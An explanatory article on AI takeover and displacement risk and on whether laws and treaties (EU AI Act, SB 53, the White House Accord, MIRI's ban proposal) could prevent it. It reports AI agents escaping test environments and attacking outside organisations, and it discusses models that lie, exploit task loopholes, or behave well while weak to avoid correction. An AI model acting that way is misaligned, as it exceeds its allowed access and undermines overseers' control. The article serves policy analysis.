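# Whether legislation on AI development can prevent AI from displacing humans as the dominant species

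## What it would mean for AI to displace humans

Humans decide more about what happens on Earth than any other species does, including which forests stand, where rivers run, and which animals to breed or let die out. Some researchers, legislators and heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies fear that AI systems could take over this position, and many of them want binding law on AI development to prevent this. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, worries them more than the systems on sale today. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that the field is trying to build ASI without knowing how to do it safely. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable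 takeover is overblown. He fears centralised control of AI more, because AI will filter the information people get.

The idea that machines could displace humans is older than the electronic computer. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that humans were building the creature that would succeed them as master of the earth. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, expected machines to take control at some stage.

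### Dominance as control

In the debate about AI, the dominant species is the one in control, whose decisions determine what happens to the others. Ecologists often use the term differently, for a species that makes up most of the individuals or biomass in a place. Humans would not be dominant by that measure, since ants outnumber them and bacteria outweigh them.

Gorillas' survival depends almost entirely on what people decide about logging, farming, hunting and national parks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this into the "gorilla problem": if people build something more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the same position. You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, an entry in an online guide, recounts that the ancestors of gorillas and humans parted ten million years ago, that humans became more intelligent, and that the gorillas'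 future now depends on human choices. The argument does not depend on malice, since people's threat to gorillas came from wanting timber and farmland in the places where gorillas lived. The Next Web gives Russell's question as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worked the same thought into a longer argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI becomes better at exactly those tasks and does not want to obey, humans become the second most powerful "species" on the planet. Ngo needs four premises to get there:

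- People will build AI much more intelligent than themselves.
- Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with human goals.
- Building them would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

He claims only that there is a significant chance of all this "without a concerted effort to prevent it". Law is one form such an effort could take, and it could target any of the premises. A ban on ASI would aim to stop people from building it, restrictions on autonomous agents would address the second item on the list, and compulsory safety research would address the conflict of goals. That research belongs to the field of alignment, where researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

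The comparison with gorillas is weak because gorillas had no hand in making humans, whereas people choose which AI systems to train, what data to use, and whether to switch them on. Ngo grants that AI development and human evolution are not fully analogous. Greater intelligence also would not by itself give AI control over humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure analysis from October 2026, lists many mechanisms of severe harm, including badly specified goals, weak oversight and competitive deployment, but requires a further argument for how any of them could lead to a permanent end state despite safeguards and chances of recovery.

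### Routes to displacement, and two hard cases

Displacement means that AI systems, rather than humans, come to decide what happens to the world and to humans, and humans have no practical way to reverse this. A temporary loss of control is therefore not displacement. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their isolated test environment and attacked another firm, Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press account. OpenAI lost control of the agents for a time, but it could still shut them down.

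Extinction is also different from displacement, though the two overlap. Terrorists who designed a virus with the help of AI might kill everyone without any AI system deciding anything. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that humans could permanently lose their say in what happens without any acute catastrophe.

Displacement could happen in several ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes. This would require at least one system to have aims its developers did not intend and the means to act on them. In gradual disempowerment, humans hand over work and decisions step by step, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, described this process in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He said people already delegate decisions to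 AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy. In succession by choice, some humans give the world to AI because they consider it a worthy heir, as a few writers do, and everyone else might have no say.

These routes pose very different problems for a lawmaker. A takeover requires some company to train or release a dangerous system, and a rule on development can target that step. Gradual disempowerment might happen through millions of lawful purchases of products that work as advertised. The routes can also reinforce each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that institutions that depend on AI protect less well against a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up the loss of human power.

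Under this definition, humans would remain dominant even if AI did nearly all the work, from surgery to bookkeeping, and most people had lost their jobs and perhaps their incomes, as long as humans could effectively order the machines to stop or to do something else. If switching the systems off would leave cities without food within a week, humans would not have effective command, and the case would become one of gradual disempowerment. The definition also does not require that many people share the command. If one government or company ruled everyone else through obedient AI, the result would be a human tyranny, close to what LeCun fears, and a law that prevented displacement might do nothing about it.

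An AI that nobody could overrule would displace humans even if it kept them healthy and at peace. People would live like gorillas in a well-run national park, whose comfort depends on a policy that the wardens can change. The definition of displacement covers only who makes the decisions. It leaves open whether displacement would be bad, and someone could reasonably prefer that world to the present one.

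### How companies make frontier models, and where law can step in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company first needs many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres with a very large power supply. It collects text, computer code, images, and tasks whose answers a program can check, then trains the model on this data. During training, the chips run the data through a huge network of numbers, compare the output with the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

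Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Nobody writes these numbers by hand or can tell from reading them what the model will do, so companies have to test it. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them for anyone to download. A model published this way has open weights, and no one can recall it.

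A legislature can intervene at several points. It can control chip sales or require data centres to register. It can prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. It can regulate the period between training and release, when the developer tests the model and often already uses it internally, and it can set conditions for release and later use. Rules are easier to enforce at the early points because few firms make advanced chips and few can afford the largest training runs. Once a dangerous model's weights are on thousands of private computers, enforcement requires finding every copy. Training data is harder to control than chips because much of it is public and easy to copy.

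In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build their own. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into this process. If he is right, the decisive steps could happen inside a company before it releases anything, and a law that applies only from release would come too late.

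Researchers disagree about whether the process has begun. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers. Of these, 26.2% thought that AI can already do this, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Existing experiments do not settle the question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including ones that improve its ability to make further changes, but cautions that such results do not show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

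The rules a legislature could pass run roughly from weak to strong.

| Kind of rule | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | They may build and release anything they describe truthfully |
| Testing and audit | Developers test models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check | They may release a model that did badly, unless the law attaches a consequence |
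| Licensing | Developers obtain official approval before they train or release | Anything the authority approves |
| Limits on scale or speed | Developers stay under a cap on training compute, or raise it only so fast | Anything under the cap, including better methods that need less compute |
| Prohibition | Nobody builds the kind of system that the law names | Everything outside the legal definition |
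| Treaty | States bind one another to apply such rules | Whatever happens in states that stay out or cheat |

The order is approximate. A licensing authority that refuses every application is in effect a ban, and a treaty that requires only disclosure is weaker than one country's ban. A treaty comes last because it extends a rule across borders. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, belongs with the limits on speed. Companies can also promise any of these things voluntarily, but they can later back out. TVW reports that President Trump has preferred a partnership of this kind, in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

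### Preventing, delaying, lowering the odds

A law prevents displacement only if displacement never happens, because it can happen only once and, by definition, nobody can undo it. This is a stricter standard than the one people apply to murder, which they say the law prevents because fewer murders happen than would without it. A law that stops nine dangerous projects has still failed if a tenth leads to AI taking control.

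Even a small annual risk of displacement accumulates over time. Suppose the chance of displacement is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent. The chance of avoiding displacement for *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To use invented rates, a risk of 5% a year gives a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of avoiding displacement for 50 years. If a law cut the risk to 1% a year, that chance would rise to about 60%. This would be a major achievement, but the chance of displacement would still be about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century.

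If a law only delayed the risk, removing it completely for ten years before the 5% annual risk returned, the chance of getting through the 50 years would rise modestly, from 8% to about 13%. But if researchers used the ten years to learn how to control such systems, and the later risk were 1% a year instead of 5%, the chance would be about 67%. The value of a pause therefore depends mainly on what people do during it.

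Strict prevention would reduce the risk of displacement to zero and keep it there. Short of that, the yearly risk has to keep falling, because any constant risk, however small, makes displacement certain in the long run. A yearly risk that starts at 5% and halves every decade leaves about a 36% chance that displacement never happens. A law that lowers the risk only once must therefore eventually be followed by something that keeps lowering it, whether better alignment, stronger institutions or stricter law.

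### What experts estimate

Nobody has measured the real rate, but there are surveys, including a series by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake.

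For the general question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

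The survey question's wording suits this subject fairly well because it covers lasting loss of power as well as death. People who quote the result tend to leave out the loss of power. Scher, for example, told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which is a stronger claim than the respondents made. The question also has no date, so the 10% can't be converted into a yearly rate.

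The respondents' estimates varied widely around the median. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The respondents also disagreed on a remedy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

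There are reasons to treat all these figures with caution. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 round framed its question, and the wording does affect answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share of respondents in that round who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked. In the newest round, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but did not expect full automation of all occupations until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether their probabilities are meaningful. Who is surveyed can matter more than any other factor. The audience at a public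 event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the event began. AI Impacts also thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

Several AI researchers have recently given their own estimates of the chance that AI kills all humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put it above 10% within the next decade, though he rated the risk from current models as low. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in a September 2026 interview, but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no timeframe.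 These are the opinions of individuals who chose to speak, and they cover only extinction.

Two other surveys from 2026 cover related risks but don't measure the chance that AI will displace humans. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030. The level below catastrophic, "severe", ends at a million deaths, so a catastrophic event could still leave humans firmly in charge. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% of 103 respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. That sample is small, and the question was about a risk rather than an outcome.

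The AI Impacts question does not specify what governments will do in the meantime, which matters more for a question about law than the size of the samples. A reader who commented on Hanania's essay pointed out that some estimates may be low because the forecaster expects states to ban or curb the technology, in which case it makes no sense to cite them as a reason against doing so. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly, that is about 33% a year, against roughly 1% a year for Hubinger's 10% in a decade. Part of this roughly thirtyfold difference between the two specialists may come from different assumptions about what governments will do.

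## What the AI laws in force require

Frontier developers have legal duties in the European Union, California and China, and will have them in New York from 1 January 2027. Most of these duties concern assessing risks and disclosing them. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. How much these laws could help prevent displacement depends largely on whether they apply before a model goes on sale and whether anyone can order a developer to stop.

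### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of software, but the important part for frontier developers is the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model trained with less compute in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may change the threshold as methods improve, and according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, it is reviewing the figure.

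The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to notify arises while the model is still in development.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

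According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which would include displacement as well as much smaller failures. The developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable. Signatories also agree not to continue developing, selling or using a model whose risks they have found unacceptable.

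That undertaking is the closest EU rules come to a duty to stop building something, but the developer makes the judgement using criteria it wrote. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must send a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before the model goes on sale. It does not have to wait for the Office to approve the report.

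The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a developer comply with its duties, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. It may also request extra safeguards if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

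A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine afterwards.

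Article 93 mainly gives the Commission power over products. It does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run or stop a company from using a model on its own servers, although the Commission might argue that "mitigation measures" is broad enough to cover both. A recall would also achieve little against models with openly released weights.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Catastrophic risks include the risk that a model evades its developer's control and so contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious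 injuries or to over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If recursive self-improvement begins before any release, California might learn of the danger in time from these summaries. SB 53 gives the state little power to act on that information, though. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but no official can use the law to block a model.

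The law makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. A developer that promised in its framework to stop training at a certain level of risk would break the law if it continued past that level. But it could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act will work much like California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

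Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, and California has another measure, SB 813. Under the version of SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would approve independent private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have a defence if sued over harm the model had caused. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but they could still sell uncertified models.

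### China

China's binding rules apply mostly to services that the public can use. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers such a service in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator reviews a service before its public launch, and of the requirements in these laws, this comes closest to licensing. Officials can also order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Fines depend on other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

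The review mostly checks whether a system produces politically forbidden material, discriminates, or leaks personal information. A model could pass it and still be very good at escaping human control. The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train an extremely capable model and use it for AI research without being subject to the Measures.

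### What Washington asks for

The US federal government has no procedure for approving AI models. The partnership between developers and intelligence agencies that President Trump prefers rests on Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, and the order sets no penalty for a bad result.

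Section 3(c) of the order bars reading its frontier-model provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the order imposes neither. A company that hopes for federal contracts may find it hard to refuse the government early access, but no federal rule requires it to agree. Only pending bills, such as the FRONTIER Act described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would give the federal government the power to suspend a dangerous model.

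On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The monitoring is supposed to cover training as well as deployment, so the Accord would apply earlier than much of the binding law. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

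Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test. It may be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, considers this an advantage of the Accord. But such a case could only hold a company to promises that the companies themselves chose.

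Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As of 5 October, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The Force has since sought dates for the companies' promises, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the two sides met on 3 December. The companies agreed to deadlines, which are voluntary, like the Accord itself. They are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

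| Rule | What triggers it | Maximum penalty | Can an official stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, by having it withdrawn or recalled from the market |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
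| China's Interim Measures | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China | Depends on other laws | Yes, by suspending the service |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's decision to take part | None | No |
| White House Accord | The company's signature | None | No |

### Limits on capability and speed

None of the rules in the table limits how capable a model may become or how fast capabilities may grow. Crossing a compute threshold in the EU or California only adds to a developer's duties. A company that has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and met those duties may go on to train one with 10²⁸. It does not have to wait between generations of models or show that it can control the current model before training a stronger one. The EU can withdraw a model from sale, but the developer could still begin work on its successor.

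US export controls on advanced chips, which mainly target China, come closer to slowing AI developers down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A chip shortage can delay the companies it affects, but they are still allowed to build whatever they can with the chips they have. American developers face no comparable restriction at home.

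### The incidents of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was one of several cases in which AI agents under test entered outside systems. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website between May and August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October that Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had also lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

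The EU's AI Act may not have applied to any of this. The Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI nevertheless filed a serious incident report with the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required one. If it did, the deadline was short. According to BCLP, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

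A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the exclusion holds while a model is in testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers dispute this reading, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports doubts about the Act's reach. Even if the Commission is right, the Act would not cover a model in a test environment until the barrier around that environment had failed, and that barrier was the safeguard that mattered in July. Applying the Act at that point would be tolerable if the company could reverse the escape, but too late if it could not.

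The Commission has so far responded with questions. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the rules. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission sent the further questions because it still lacked an overall picture. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Stricter reporting deadlines would not solve that problem, because a developer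 can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. They said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would apply the law to a stage before the escape. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

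American law gave the authorities less basis to act. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable by itself only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the agents hurt anyone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether agents that left a cybersecurity test fit that description. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when a company's agents leave a test against its wishes.

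According to Virkkunen, several US states have opened investigations. Clayton said the federal government had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, but he did not name a law that imposes this responsibility. His task force is considering whether to make incident reporting mandatory, and its recommendations to Trump are due by 1 February 2027.

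## The case for banning superintelligence by law and treaty

No law in force forbids a company to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a legal ban on developing it, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of signatories in late 2025 in the tens of thousands. The statement leaves open who would decide whether the two conditions are met, and people could sign it for different reasons, from fear of extinction to fear of losing their jobs.

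### The argument for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds ASI with methods and understanding like today's, all humans will die. MIRI's technical governance team, to which Scher belongs, shares their worry but rests its proposal on a weaker claim: that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The argument has six steps:

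- People can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
- Present methods would not make it pursue human aims.
- Humans could not recover from that failure.
- Only a halt to development reduces the risk enough.
- States can make a halt work.
- They need to act now.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the book's argument to stress-test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the grounds for their decisions. They chose it because it involves great uncertainty and very high stakes. They note that in such cases, structural and theoretical arguments may have to replace direct measurements. Because no superintelligence exists to measure, the claims about the danger rest partly on inference from weaker systems.

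The claim that people can build ASI rests on the pace of progress so far. Scher and colleagues point out that within five years the field went from programs that couldn't hold a conversation to models that solve hard exam questions and write much of some companies' code. Many developers openly aim to surpass humans at every cognitive task. If AI takes over AI research, which some independent experts expect between 2028 and 2033, it might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so. Skill at tasks with checkable answers also may not carry over to everything else people do. These doubts weaken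 the claim that ASI is close more than the claim that people can build it.

The next step in the argument is that alignment is hard. Engineers do not write a model's aims into it, and no one can predict with any certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, yet people now drink diet soda, which has almost no calories. Scher and colleagues point to failures in current models. Users get around models' restrictions with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The team argues that if developers can't solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to align an ASI in time.

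This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the book's. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, so jailbreaks show that developers can't enforce limits, not that models have dangerous aims of their own. Exploiting loopholes is closer to the failure that MIRI fears, and the attack on Hugging Face was closer still. But to conclude from unintended behaviour that an ASI would remove humans from power, one also needs an account of the goals very capable systems tend to pursue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim about alignment. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, above 10% within a decade, would be enough for MIRI's governance team, but it is far below the near-certainty in the book's title.

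Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from one that left an AI system able to stop people from correcting it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure, so developers would have no chance to practise on them. An optimist could reply that capabilities will grow in small steps, each with its own warnings. In July, for example, OpenAI lost control of its agents, shut them down, and had the chance to learn from the failure. If each failure is only slightly worse than the last, developers might fix the underlying problem in time. That is less likely if recursive self-improvement makes the steps large, or if a system understands that people will correct it when it misbehaves and so has a reason to behave well while it is weak.

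Governments that accept MIRI's account of the danger could still choose responses other than a ban, such as licensing developers, strengthening defences against AI attacks, merging the leading projects into a single international one, or helping one country race ahead while slowing its rivals. Scher and colleagues reject all of these as inadequate because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including regulators and any international standards body. They also compare AI with nuclear power, where governments impose strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They do not expect companies to stop voluntarily either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, yet his company builds frontier models. Any company that stopped alone would expect a competitor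 to take its place.

One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 10% figure for AI summarises opinions that range from almost nothing to near-certainty. The proposed halt is also close to strict licensing, since an authority that refused every application until it received proof of alignment would stop ASI just as a ban would. The choice between them depends mostly on whether one trusts an authority to keep refusing while companies, investors and generals press it to approve.

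An attempted halt could be justified even if it might fail. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of extinction is 10% and the attempt has a 30% chance of preventing it, the attempt lowers the risk by three percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is 240 million expected deaths avoided, which would justify very large economic costs. But the same arithmetic could count against a ban if a failed attempt drove the work into secret military projects with worse safeguards, since that might raise the risk by as much as a successful attempt would lower it.

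MIRI thinks a halt can work mainly because frontier training needs so many specialised chips that states can find and count them. Its claim that governments would cooperate has less support. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better, and think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could pressure or suppress the rest. This is a forecast about how governments will behave, and the team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

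Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban in Congress, cites Ronald Reagan as a precedent. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes him saying that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev although he was a committed anti-communist. The example shows that rivals can bind themselves when both fear the same weapon. They would have to give up more under an AI treaty, though, because missiles have no use in peacetime, while AI slightly better than today's could bring a country new drugs, higher productivity and a stronger army.

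Finally, MIRI wants governments to act early because delay could make a halt impossible to monitor. Chips will spread, more firms may learn to make them, and AI may begin to speed up its own development. Anyone who thinks ASI is decades away will worry instead that a halt would deny the world decades of better AI, under rules designed for a technology that might be obsolete before anyone could build ASI. Scher and colleagues want their agreement ready for when leaders decide to act, though they do not expect governments to adopt it immediately. Preparing a text takes little effort, even if leaders never use it.

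### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues turned the argument into a draft treaty. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members, and other states with great power or special leverage over AI could join later. The team wants to keep the council small so that few parties have to agree to rule changes. They want as many countries as possible to join the treaty itself, because if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

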